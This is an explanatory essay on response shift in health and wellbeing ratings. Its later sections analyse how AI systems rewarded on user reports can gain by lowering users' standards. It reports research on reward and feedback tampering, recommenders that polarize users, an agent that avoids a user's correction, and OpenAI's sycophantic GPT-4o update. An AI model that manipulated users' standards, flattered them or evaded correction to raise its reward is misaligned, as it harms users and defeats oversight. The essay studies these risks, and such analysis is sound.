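The most widely used statistical method comes from Oort, who proposed it in 2005. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021), in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, explain it with nine questions that cancer patients answer before and after chemotherapy, three each on physical, mental and social health. The model assumes that a patient's ratings of nausea, pain and fatigue all reflect one underlying level of physical health, which statisticians call a latent factor. Nobody can observe it, but researchers can estimate it from what the three ratings have in common. Each rating is then

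rating = τ + λξ + error,

where ξ is the patient's level on the factor. The intercept τ is the average rating among patients whose level is 0. The loading λ is the number of points by which the rating rises when the level rises by 1. The error covers everything particular to that question.

If patients still use the questions in the same way, a given level of physical health should produce the same average rating before and after chemotherapy, so τ and λ should stay the same. Oort matched each kind of response shift to a different change in these numbers:

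- A changed intercept indicates recalibration. Patients who get used to nausea may give it a lower rating than before at the same level of physical health.
- A changed loading value indicates reprioritization. If the loading of anxiety on mental health rises, anxiety has become more closely tied to the rest of mental health, perhaps because patients now worry about whether the treatment is working.
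- A changed pattern of loadings indicates reconceptualization. If work relations used to load only on social health and now load on physical health too, patients may have begun to think of work as a matter of what their bodies allow.

The match is weakest for reprioritization, because a loading describes how ratings vary together across patients, not how much something matters to one person. For example, if test results frighten some patients more than they sadden them, the loading of anxiety could rise even though no one gives anxiety more weight.

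Researchers apply the method in four steps:

1. They build a model that fits the answers on both occasions, with intercepts and loadings free to differ between the two.
2. They force all intercepts and loadings to be equal on both occasions. If the model now fits much worse, there is response shift somewhere.
3. They release the constraints one at a time, keep the release that improves the fit most, and repeat until further releases hardly help.
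4. They leave these differences in the model and compare the average level of the factor on the two occasions. Any difference counts as true change.

In *Response shift after coronary revascularization*, a study of patients treated for narrowed heart arteries, holding the intercepts and loadings equal over time in step 2 made the model fit significantly worse (p = 0.027). Allowing two of them to change was enough to restore the fit. Both changes had small effects. Limits on daily activities became more closely tied to physical health (0.12 standard deviations), and patients rated their vitality 0.14 standard deviations lower than before at the same level of health.

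### Splitting a change into its parts

With the numbers from the final model, researchers can split the average change in any rating into three parts. If κ is the average level of the factor, and 1 and 2 mark the two occasions, then

change in average rating = (τ₂ − τ₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁)κ₂ + λ₁(κ₂ − κ₁).

The three terms are the change in the intercept, the effect of the changed loading, and true change. Researchers usually set κ₁ to 0, which reduces the last term to λ₁κ₂.

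Suppose the intercept of an energy rating rises from 5 to 5.4 and its loading from 1 to 1.5, while average physical health falls from 0 to −0.6. The average energy rating then falls from 5 to 5.4 − 1.5 × 0.6 = 4.5. This change of −0.5 is the sum of +0.4 from the intercept, −0.3 from the loading and −0.6 from true change, so response shift makes the decline look 0.1 points smaller than it is.

The split between the first two terms depends on where researchers set the factor's zero, which is a convention. If they set the starting average at 2 instead of 0, the same data give −0.6 for the intercept term and +0.7 for the loading term. The two still add up to 0.1, and true change is still −0.6. So when both the intercept and the loading change, the method can estimate the total effect of response shift on the rating, but the share it assigns to recalibration is arbitrary.

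Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2015), in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change*, applied the method to single questions of the SF-36, a common health survey. In their study, 437 cancer patients answered the survey before chemotherapy or radiotherapy and again four weeks after treatment began. In the second survey, patients reported 0.30 standard deviations less nervousness and 0.16 standard deviations less happiness than their other answers about mental health would predict.

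The largest effect was on bathing and dressing, one of ten activities that the survey uses to measure physical functioning. In the model, recalibration accounted for an improvement of 0.51 standard deviations on this item. Before the researchers allowed for response shift, physical functioning seemed to have improved slightly. After they did, the result was a small decline that could easily be due to chance.

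But the patients' answers about bathing and dressing had hardly changed. Before treatment, 83 percent said they were not limited at all, and four weeks later 85 percent did. The share who were limited a lot rose from 3 to 4 percent, and the average answer was the same both times. The 0.51 comes from a preliminary step that treats the three possible answers as ranges on a hidden continuous scale with a bell-shaped distribution. Because slightly more patients chose each of the extreme answers at follow-up, the model estimates a wider spread, and the hidden average must then be higher to keep 85 percent of patients in the top range. This step also assumes that the boundaries between the answers have not moved, which researchers cannot test when a question has only three answers. The most striking response shift in the study therefore depends largely on an assumption about the shape of a distribution.

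### When most of the answers shift together

Oort's method can detect recalibration of one question only by comparing it with the others. Suppose four questions measure wellbeing, each has a loading of 1, and wellbeing has not changed. If people become more lenient on one question, so that its intercept rises by 0.5, the other three averages stay the same and the method can flag that question. If people become more lenient by 0.5 on all four, every average rises by 0.5, just as it would after a real gain of 0.5 in wellbeing. A model with no response shift therefore fits perfectly, and the researchers conclude that wellbeing has improved.

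The cases in between are no more reassuring:

| Questions on which people become more lenient by 0.5 | Simplest explanation that fits the averages |
|---|---|
| One of four | No gain in wellbeing; one question recalibrated upwards |
| Two of four | Either no gain and two questions recalibrated upwards, or a gain of 0.5 and two recalibrated downwards |
| Three of four | A gain of 0.5; the one unchanged question recalibrated downwards |
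| All four | A gain of 0.5; no recalibration |

A longer questionnaire doesn't solve this, because each new question adds one average to explain and one intercept that might explain it. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* points out that researchers have to assume response shift affects only a minority of the questions. That assumption is reasonable if patients have got used to one symptom, but less so if they have met people who are much worse off and now judge everything in their own lives more generously. Oort's method would count that general change as better health. This may be one reason structural equation models detect response shift in only 8 percent of tests.

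When only two questions measure something, the method cannot identify which one has shifted. The SF-36 has one question about how much pain patients have and another about how much it interferes with their work. Ratings of interference improved, while ratings of pain got slightly worse. Verdam and colleagues attributed the shift to the question about the amount of pain, and the estimated underlying change was then a small, non-significant improvement. The model would have fitted equally well if they had attributed the shift to the interference question, but the estimated change would have been a slight worsening.

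Even a question that clearly stands out may do so because the treatment helped most with that problem, as in the insomnia trials, rather than because patients' standards changed. Verdam and colleagues give a painkiller as an example of such a treatment. To rule out that explanation, researchers need to know what treatment patients received, or measure something that could explain a changed standard, such as whom patients compare themselves with.

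Researchers must also choose which intercepts to release in step 3. Releasing the intercept of "family relations" may improve the fit exactly as much as releasing that of "friendships", and after either release the other becomes unnecessary. Verdam and colleagues recommend trying several orders of release and placing more trust in the shifts that keep appearing. They accept that this takes judgement and that researchers may reach different results.

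Small samples add to the uncertainty. In *Power analyses for measurement model misspecification and response shift detection* (2024), Verdam calculated how often the usual test in step 1 would reject a model of the SF-36 that wrongly left out two medium-sized links between the survey's scales and the underlying factors. With 200 patients, the test had a 26 percent chance of rejecting the model, and an 80 percent chance would take more than 500 patients. If a faulty model is not rejected in step 1, the later steps can produce false response shifts or miss real ones.

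### Item response models

Oort's method works with average ratings, while item response models describe how people choose between neighbouring answers, such as "not very often" and "quite often". Dubuy, Blanchin and colleagues (2026), in *Rasch models to assess the impact of lack of measurement invariance*, use a version in which, for a person with anxiety level θ,

log (chance of answer p / chance of answer p − 1) = θ − δₚ.

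The threshold δₚ is the level of anxiety at which two neighbouring answers are equally likely, and recalibration is a change in the thresholds. The team gave 446 people with early-stage breast cancer or melanoma a questionnaire on anxiety and depression one month and six months after diagnosis. One question is about a frightened feeling that something awful is about to happen. Its thresholds rose by 0.56, so at the same level of anxiety, the odds of choosing the more frightened of two neighbouring answers fell by 43 percent.

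Like Oort's method, the equation cannot distinguish a uniform shift in the thresholds from a change in anxiety. If every threshold of every question rises by 0.56, the answers change exactly as they would if everyone's anxiety fell by 0.56. Dubuy and colleagues therefore fix the change in anxiety at 0 when they let all the thresholds move, and they use that model only to test whether there is any recalibration. If there is, they start again with all thresholds held constant and let the thresholds of one question move at a time. *How to Investigate the Effects of Groups on Changes*, which describes the procedure, compares this with a common technique for studying differences between groups, in which researchers test each question assuming that all the others have held steady.

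In the same study, breast cancer patients' depression seemed to rise by 0.34 between the two surveys, a highly significant increase. After adjustment for recalibration, the rise was 0.003. Two of the seven depression questions accounted for the difference. At the same level of depression, patients had become more likely to say they felt slowed down and no longer enjoyed things as they used to. Dubuy and colleagues suggest that fatigue from the cancer and its treatment may be responsible. If so, patients may have felt slowed down because they really were, and their standards may not have changed. The adjustment would still be useful, since being slowed down by chemotherapy is not depression, but it would be wrong to call the change recalibration.

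According to Dubuy and colleagues, simulations showed that this procedure detects recalibration better than Oort's and raises fewer false alarms. The basic version cannot detect reprioritization because it assumes that every question is equally sensitive to the underlying level, but versions that let the sensitivity vary can detect it.

### Patients who shift in different ways

Both kinds of model estimate one set of intercepts or thresholds for the whole group on each occasion, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out, as in other group averages. These shifts make individual ratings scatter more widely around the model's predictions, but researchers often ignore this scatter because it doesn't affect the average change.

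One remedy is to sort patients into groups first. With at least three rounds of data, researchers can predict each patient's quality of life from health, treatment and other known influences, using a mixed model, which accounts for repeated answers from the same person. The residual is the patient's reported rating minus the predicted one. If the model predicts 60, 50 and 45 for a patient who reports 60, 55 and 55, the residuals are 0, 5 and 10, so this patient rates their life more and more favourably than expected given their health. Someone who is always 5 points above the prediction may just be cheerful, so researchers subtract each patient's average residual and look only at changes over time. A second model then groups patients whose residuals change in similar ways.

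*Identifying patterns of adaptation in breast cancer patients with cancer‐related fatigue* combines the two approaches. The researchers sorted patients by their residuals, then applied Oort's method to each group and found that response shifts differed between groups. But the method still assumes that most patients within a group shift in the same way. The second analysis also treats the sorting as certain, even though some patients could belong to either group.

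Residuals also contain everything the prediction leaves out. A patient's residuals may rise because of a new grandchild, or move up and down because of cognitive impairment. They will also rise if the patient has adapted and really feels better than people in that state of health usually do. Residuals alone therefore cannot distinguish hedonic adaptation from a changed use of the scale.

Another way to find groups is to build a regression tree, which repeatedly splits patients by characteristics such as age or disease activity until each branch contains people whose ratings changed by similar amounts. If the patients in one branch got worse by clinical measures but gave better ratings, researchers may infer recalibration. To detect reprioritization, they can build a random forest, a large set of trees grown from random samples of the same data, and measure how much each area of life helps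 predict the overall rating. If the best predictor changes from physical health to social life over time, patients' priorities may have changed.

Trees can find combinations of characteristics that nobody thought to test. But with many characteristics to choose from, they can also find groups that exist only by chance, so researchers need to check the groups on new data. Inferring recalibration also requires an accurate clinical measure. Here too, people with the same characteristics must shift in the same direction, or their changes will cancel out within the branch.

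### Life events as a fixed measure

National surveys often have just one question on life satisfaction, which leaves no other answers to compare it with. Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, used major life events as the fixed point instead. If losing a job does as much harm to wellbeing today as it did in 1991, but lowers ratings by less, each step of the scale must now cover more wellbeing. In Prati and Senik's notation, where a rating is (h − k)/d, an event that changes latent wellbeing by a fixed amount Δh changes the rating by Δh/d. So if β is the measured effect of the event,

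d = β in the first period / β in the later period.

An effect that falls by half implies that the steps of the scale have become twice as large. A shift of the whole scale, k, cancels out, so this method can detect only a stretch.

Harrison analysed about 650,000 observations from a German panel between 1991 and 2022. From 13 candidate events, he chose the five that had data from the start and clearly affected ratings in each full five-year period: unemployment, separation, the death of a partner, a new relationship, and moving in with a partner. He compared each person's rating with their rating a year earlier, and adjusted for age and for how common the event was at the time. The average effect of the five events on ratings, with more weight given to precise estimates, fell by about 35 percent. If the bottom of the scale has stayed in place, the average German rating of about 7.4 in recent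 years would be about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s.

The average combines very different results for the five events. The effect of unemployment fell from about 0.6 points to 0.3, and the effect of moving in with a partner also fell clearly. The evidence of a fall is weaker for new relationships, and the effects of separation and bereavement showed no clear change. A stretched scale should shrink all five effects in the same proportion. Harrison replies that the estimates for separation and bereavement are imprecise. For bereavement in 2020–2022, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 37 percent to a rise of 72 percent, so a fall of 35 percent is only just possible.

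The events may also have changed. Losing a job hurts less if people expect to find another soon, and moving in with someone may mean less if couples see it as less of a commitment. Harrison calls these explanations ad hoc and hard to test, but they fit the pattern rather well, since the meaning of a partner's death has probably changed least and its estimated effect did not fall. He did test whether growing wealth protects people against the effects of events. The decline remained when he allowed for income, which counts against that explanation but is also a problem for rescaling. If higher living standards had raised people's idea of a 10, allowing for income should have removed much of the decline, so the reason the scale stretched, if it did, is unknown.

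A stretched scale implies that Germans have become happier only if we make a further assumption about the bottom of the scale. If a 0 now stands for a life about 4 points worse than it did in the 1990s, the same data imply no gain in happiness. This is plausible, since many Americans told Prati and Senik that their idea of the worst possible life had become worse. Harrison's figures are therefore some evidence that the scale has stretched, but weak evidence that wellbeing has risen.

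### Whether ratings still predict what people do

People who give their jobs or relationships low satisfaction ratings are more likely to leave them, so if people start using the scale differently, the chance of leaving at each rating should change. In German survey data from 1990 to 2022, the link between ratings and decisions to leave did not weaken and may have grown slightly stronger.

Whether this counts against rescaling depends on the shape of the link, which determines the effect of a stretch. Suppose each point of latent satisfaction lowers a worker's yearly chance of quitting by 1 percentage point. A fall of 35 percent in the effects of life events implies d = 1/0.65, or about 1.54. Each reported point would then cover 1.54 points of latent satisfaction and lower the chance of quitting by 1.54 percentage points, so the link would become stronger.

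Now suppose that extra satisfaction makes less difference to people who are already satisfied, so that the chance of quitting is 1/h, where h is the latent level of satisfaction. On the old scale, the chance falls from 20 percent at a rating of 5 to 16.7 percent at a rating of 6. The link between ratings and quitting is weaker on the stretched scale, where the same ratings correspond to latent levels of 7.7 and 9.2 and the chance falls only from 13.0 to 10.8 percent.

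Even a stable link between ratings and behavior would not prove that people still use the scale in the same way. In 1997 the psychometrician Roger Millsap showed that, under realistic conditions, a test that predicts equally well in two groups with different average levels must measure them differently. If Germans really have become happier, a stable link would therefore suggest that their use of the scale has changed. People's alternatives also change. Workers may expect more of a job because other jobs have improved, but they also have better jobs to move to. They may be just as likely to quit at a rating of 5 as workers were thirty years ago, even though a 5 now represents a better job.

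## Why a system rewarded for user reports can gain by changing standards

When developers train an AI system on user reports, training makes whatever behaviour raised the reports more frequent. If some of that behaviour raises reports by changing users' standards, training will produce more of it. Illness, war and economic growth can also change the standards people rate by, but higher ratings don't make these more likely.

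The argument that this can happen has five premises:

1. Developers train the system on user reports, or use reports to choose between versions of it.
2. The system's actions can change users' standards.
3. Changing a standard is sometimes easier than improving a life.
4. Training or selection can find actions that change standards.
5. Nothing in the objective penalizes such actions.

If all five premises hold, a system can score better by changing users' rating standards, even if it leaves the users worse off. The premises do not imply that this happens often, or that every change in standards is bad.

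### Three policies and their scores

Suppose the developers of a wellbeing app test three policies, or rules for how the app behaves. Prati and Senik use the reporting function report = (h − k)/d, so a user who starts with h = 6, k = 0 and d = 1 reports 6.

Policy A gives advice on sleep, which helps a little and doesn't change the user's standard. Policy B responds to every complaint by reminding the user that other people have it worse, which persuades them to stay in a bad job. Policy C helps the user find a better job, where they see from the lives of people they meet how much more is possible.

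| Policy | Latent wellbeing (h) | Standard (k) | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| A | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| B | 5.5 | −1.5 | 7.0 |
| C | 7.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Developers who keep the policy with the highest reports will keep B, the only one that does harm. Policy C helps most but produces the lowest reports, lower than having no app.

As long as d stays at 1, the change in the report equals the change in h minus the change in k, so lowering the standard by a point raises the score as much as raising wellbeing by a point. Shrinking the scale has a similar effect. If policy B left the bottom of the scale in place and lowered only the user's idea of the best possible life, so that d fell to 0.79, the user would still report a wellbeing of 5.5 as about 7.

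The ranking is wrong because the standard moves further than wellbeing does. If the standard always moved in the same direction as wellbeing but only half as far, A would score 6.25, B 5.75 and C 6.5, which is the right order. Kaiser's findings on unemployment and widowhood look more like this second case, so an ordinary harmful event is unlikely to work like policy B. But training keeps the behaviour that scores highest, and a rare behaviour that moves the standard a long way will score high.

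### Earlier work on recommender systems and feedback tampering

Researchers first raised this problem about recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts and articles that people see. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system rewarded for clicks over a long period may learn to change users' interests as well as serve their existing ones.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a more general problem, feedback tampering, in which a system influences the feedback that people use to train or update its reward function. They say a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so increases its reward. In their running example, a small grid world, the agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function starts out wrongly rewarding rocks. The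 agent receives a correction if it passes the user's square, and on certain other squares it can change the reward settings itself. The best policy for a standard learner is to give both rocks and diamonds a positive reward and collect everything.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, applied the idea to people's opinions. They drew a causal diagram of a news recommender in which each recommendation can change the user's hidden opinions, and those opinions affect what the user clicks next. In their simulation, a common learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize users with its first recommendations, because polarized users clicked more reliably on later ones. Since the simulated users were designed to be polarizable, the result shows that an ordinary algorithm will find such an opportunity when there is one, but it doesn't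 show how easily real people's opinions change.

This work mostly concerns changes in users' interests rather than in their standards. A reader who becomes interested in politics clicks on more political articles, while one who becomes more lenient rates everything higher.

### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The reward function stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change, and call the result a Dynamic Reward MDP. It has five parts:

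- S, the states of the outside world.
- Θ, the "cognitive states" a person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ if the system takes action a in state s while the person is in θ.
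- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ assigns to the step from s to s′.

One action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges it. The same step can also earn different rewards from the same person at different times, so developers have to decide whose judgement counts. Over a horizon of H steps, numbered from 0 to H − 1, two of the possible objectives are

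real-time reward: maximize the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

initial reward: maximize the sum of R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The real-time and initial objectives differ only in the subscript of R. The real-time objective scores each step as the person judges it at that moment. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to this, because each click reflects the user at the time of the click. The initial objective scores every step as the person would have judged it at the start, which resembles building a reward model once and then training a system against it.

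Their main example is about a man called Bob, whom the system can expose to conspiracy theories. Doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His ratings are as follows. (Those for doing nothing come from a second example, about an AI personal trainer, which the researchers describe as mathematically identical.)

| | Rating for doing nothing | Rating for showing conspiracy theories |
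|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Under the real-time objective, a system that does nothing for H steps earns 10H. One that always shows Bob conspiracy theories earns −100 on the first step and 100 on each later one, or 100H − 200 in total. Over two steps, doing nothing earns more (20 versus 0), but over three, showing conspiracy theories does (100 versus 30), and the gap widens with every further step. The real-time objective therefore contains an influence incentive, meaning that it rewards the system for changing the person who evaluates it. Under the initial objective, every exposure earns −100, so the best policy is to do nothing.

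Carroll and colleagues argue that adding up Bob's ratings to conclude that he is better off as a conspiracy theorist makes sense only if his two states share a scale. This is the common metric that Bedeian and colleagues asked for in 1980. Bob also can't protect himself by objecting more strongly. If he could rate the change at −10,000 to stop it, his later self could raise his approval to match, and neither would have a reason to stop.

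Bob's tastes change along with his numbers, but another example from Carroll and colleagues is closer to pure recalibration. A person rates the system doing nothing at 5 and the system influencing them at 0. After the influence, the person rates these at 25 and 20. The person prefers that the system do nothing by 5 points both before and after. Yet over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The best policy under the real-time objective is therefore one that the person rejects in both states.

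If only k and d change in θ, then R_θ is (h − k)/d. For any fixed k and d, the policy that produces the most wellbeing also gets the highest total rating, so the person would rank the policies in the same order by any of their standards. The real-time objective departs from that order because it adds ratings the person gave by different standards.

### Looking less far ahead

In Bob's case, a two-step horizon is enough to remove the incentive, and some researchers have recommended short horizons for this reason. A system that learns only from the next step or two gains nothing from influence that takes weeks to increase its reward.

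But some influence increases reward immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and reduces the user's trust later, so a system with a one-step horizon will choose it and one with a longer horizon will avoid it. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to get rid of such clickbait. Such a system might, however, learn to encourage addictive use, which it could not have discovered by optimizing one click at a time.

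Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem about long horizons for simple cases with two cognitive states and no way back from the second. If the long-run average reward after the influence can be higher than the best average without it, then influence is optimal for any sufficiently long horizon, because the one-off loss of reward from influencing matters less as the number of steps grows. The theorem assumes a lasting change, so a system would gain much less from shifting a standard that recovers the morning after a conversation.

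The timing of user ratings also matters. People usually rate a conversation after it has ended, by whatever standard it has left them with. If a chatbot persuades someone that an hour of vague sympathy is the most anyone could offer, and then asks for one to five stars, the changed standard raises its rating within a single conversation. Bob likewise gives 100 if the system exposes him once and asks for his opinion afterwards, even though the horizon is only one step.

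A system can also optimize for long-term results while appearing short-sighted because it makes one choice at a time. Suppose a video service picks each video by predicting how long the user will keep watching over the whole session. The developers then retrain the predictor on sessions recorded under the current version, and repeat the process. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this procedure converges on the same policy as reinforcement learning with a long horizon. They note that real predictions are noisy and that users change in the meantime, so nobody knows how closely actual services follow the theory. A chatbot that picks replies by their predicted effect on next month's satisfaction score would have the same structure.

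### Fixing the reward model early

If developers scored the three policies of the wellbeing app by the user's original standard, A would get 6.5, B 5.5 and C 7.0, which is the right order. So when only the standard changes, an early reward model would solve the problem if it could measure how well users are doing.

In practice, reward models learn only from users' ratings, and some answers get high ratings because they lowered the user's standard before the user rated them. A frozen model keeps giving such answers high scores. It also has to score kinds of conversation that did not exist when users gave the ratings.

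When priorities change as well, a reward model trained on early ratings can also cause what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers collect his ratings, the best policy under the initial objective is to keep him one, and to win him back if he loses interest. A therapy chatbot may learn the preferences of a new patient who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. It may then keep encouraging those patterns after he would have begun to question them. Building a new reward model every few months may not help, because by then the person may ask for more of the same.

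Optimizing for people's initial preferences can even push them away from those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would make him miserable. The objective rewards the system for making him a poet and keeping him one, however much he comes to hate it.

Everitt and colleagues had found a related problem in systems that judge future outcomes by their current reward function. If such a system takes into account that people may later change the function, it has a reason to prevent the change. In the grid world, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A system that plans as if its reward function will never change has no such reason, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. However, this result assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest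 of the world. This assumption is doubtful when the function reflects a user's own standards, because people act on their standards. For example, someone who expects more from a job may leave it.

### Selection between versions, without any planning

An incentive to influence users can affect a system's behaviour even when no part of the system plans ahead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three conditions. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise performance, revealed if the learning method would tend to find that behaviour given enough training, and pursued if the system behaves that way. A learning method that ignores the future can hide an incentive that is present, and changing the method can reveal it.

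One test of this is a simple game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a learner plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating costs half a point now and brings one point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The learners updated only on the current round's reward, which gave them no incentive to cooperate, and on their own they almost never did.

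The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners now often cooperated. Some happened to cooperate, scored better because they had also cooperated in the round before, and were copied, though none had started to plan.

In a toy news recommender, the same procedure made predictions more accurate and also changed users' interests sooner and by a larger amount. The effect appeared only among learners that were right more than 60 percent of the time. As in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, Krueger and colleagues designed the environment so that users could be changed, so they measured how much selection adds to that change.

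Companies do something similar when they use ratings to choose between versions of a product. If policies A, B and C were three versions of the app, randomly assigning users to them would let the company accurately estimate the average report for each, and it would release B. Because users stay on the same version for the whole trial, a version that lowers their standards in the first week gets the resulting higher ratings in the fourth.

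Much of a winning score might come from changed standards. Suppose many versions of a system differ slightly in their effects on wellbeing and on standards, and the two effects are independent and normally distributed around zero. If the standard deviation is 0.1 points for the effects on wellbeing and 0.2 for the effects on standards, changed standards account for four fifths of the variance in reports. A version that scores 0.5 above the average will then, on average, have raised wellbeing by 0.1, with the other 0.4 coming from lowered standards. Choosing versions by reports still improves wellbeing in this example, but the reports overstate the improvement fivefold.

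The selected versions would be harmful on average only if standards moved in the same direction as wellbeing and by more than one point for each point of wellbeing. Kaiser's results suggest that standards do move with wellbeing, but by less than that. On that evidence, selection would more often exaggerate or understate benefits than choose a harmful product. Individual versions can still be exceptions, as policy B is.

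### Drift that no one optimizes

Standards can also change without anyone training or selecting for it. Prati and Senik's estimates suggest that Ukrainians rated their lives more leniently during the war. If so, no system gained from the change, but a government relying on the ratings would have missed the damage.

Changing standards can also mislead a chatbot company. Suppose its service improves by 1 point in a year, while a rival's product raises users' standards by 1 point. Satisfaction stays at 7, and the company may drop the improvements because they seem to have achieved nothing. If the rival fails instead and people come to expect less, satisfaction will rise without any improvement in the service.

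Random assignment deals with this kind of drift. If two versions run at the same time and everybody's standard rises by 1, both averages fall by 1 and the difference between them stays correct. A comparison of this year's average with last year's would include the drift. Random assignment doesn't help if the product itself causes the drift.

Drift can also begin as a side effect of training for something else. A chatbot trained only to give brief answers might gradually teach its users to expect little detail, even though its reward didn't depend on their expectations. Carroll and colleagues count a case like this as an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes the person, whatever the reason. Everitt and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires the influence itself to contribute to the reward. The narrower definition is more useful for finding the cause, since removing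 a reward for influence will not stop a side effect. But drift may not remain a side effect. If the company later checks satisfaction scores and keeps the brief chatbot because its users now seem content, their lower expectations will have contributed to that decision.

### Objections to the premises

The obvious objection to the first premise is that developers rarely rely on user reports alone. They also use expert graders, other AI models and tasks with checkable answers. How much this helps depends on how the measures are weighted. Suppose a score combines reports with another measure that tracks latent wellbeing perfectly. Policy A then scores 6.5 whatever the weights. Policy B beats policy A only if reports carry more than two thirds of the weight, and policy C beats policy A only if reports carry less than one third. A good second measure therefore needs less weight to prevent the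 worst choice than to produce the best one. But developers' other measures mostly assess whether an answer is correct or safe, and few assess how the user's life is going. Paid raters do not fully solve the problem either, because a system trained on their ratings has an incentive to influence them.

One objection to the second premise is that people's standards seem steady. Plant expects people to change how they use a scale only after something extreme, and tens of thousands of psychotherapy patients answered questionnaires in much the same way before and after treatment. If months of therapy don't change people's standards, a chatbot might not change them much either. This is a serious objection, but the questionnaire studies would not detect patients who had become more lenient about everything. People's standards for a service are also probably less fixed than their standards for a life.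 Someone who has used a chatbot for a week has little idea what a five-star answer would be, and learns it largely from the answers they get. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI systems actually change users' standards.

The third premise is the weakest in one respect. People who get good service usually come to expect more, so their standards may naturally rise, which works against the system. Lowering those standards might take more effort than being useful, especially when users can try a competitor. This is plausible for tasks such as fixing a computer program, where the user can see whether it runs, but less plausible for chronic pain, debt or loneliness. A chatbot cannot cure a bad back, but in a few sentences it can compare the user with someone who can no longer walk, which may lower the user's standards. Rising standards also create a separate problem, because a system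 that raises them can get lower reports as a result. A system with the reports of policy C would score lower than one that had done nothing.

The fourth premise can hold even though any one conversation has only a tiny effect on a user's standard. That effect would be lost among the other things that affect a single user's rating, but companies average over many users. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and each version has 10,000 users, a difference of 0.1 points is about 3.5 times its standard error, so the company would detect it easily. The typical recalibration in studies of patients is several times larger. With a trial of this size, a company could reliably detect a version that changes standards slightly, but it couldn't tell from the results whether the version had changed standards or made people slightly happier.

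The fifth premise seems to leave out the rules that developers give their systems against lying and manipulation. These rules penalize the crudest ways of changing a standard, but they apply less to policy B, under which the system never has to say anything false, since other people really do have it worse.

Leaving something out of an objective can also do active harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows this with a model in which several good things compete for limited resources. In the paper's example, a content feed provides advertising revenue, good engagement, diversity and community wellbeing, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, or 20 in total. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement maximizes those two and minimizes the others. If the minimum is zero, the total falls to about 14.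 The paper proves that people can avoid such losses, in theory, by regularly updating the objective. With user reports, however, the updates would come from people whose standards may already have changed.

A more ambitious reply to the fifth premise is to design training so that influencing the reports brings no reward. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The system can treat reports as evidence about what the user really wants, and discount reports that it has distorted. That requires a correct model of how reports arise, which here must include k and d, and nobody can observe either. Or developers can score outcomes by the judgement the user would have reached if the system had followed some fixed, safe policy. For the wellbeing app, this means rating all three policies at k = 0, which puts C first. But no uninfluenced user has lived the life being rated, so someone has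 to predict the rating such a user would give.

Penalizing every change in standards would be simpler. In the example, a penalty of more than a third of a point for each point of change, in either direction, puts policy A ahead of policy B. It also pushes policy C further down, because C changes the user's standard as much as B does. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from work on Dynamic Reward MDPs that influence on people's preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable. To put C first, developers would have to measure the change in k and add it back to each report.

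## What studies of AI systems show about users' standards and reports

Studies of AI systems can test three claims: that systems trained on user feedback learn to please users, that using these systems changes people, and that it changes the standards people use when they rate things. Only the third claim describes response shift. There is strong evidence that systems learn to please, and several trials suggest that weeks of use change people in some ways, but very few studies provide evidence about whether standards change.

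### Learning to please

The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model sycophantic. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then tried the new version on a small number of users,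 who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's release tests tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

So a large company did use users' reports both to train a model and to decide whether to release it, as the argument in the last section assumes. The case is weaker evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the sycophancy, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment. It provides no evidence about users' standards, since those who tried the new version may simply have enjoyed the praise.

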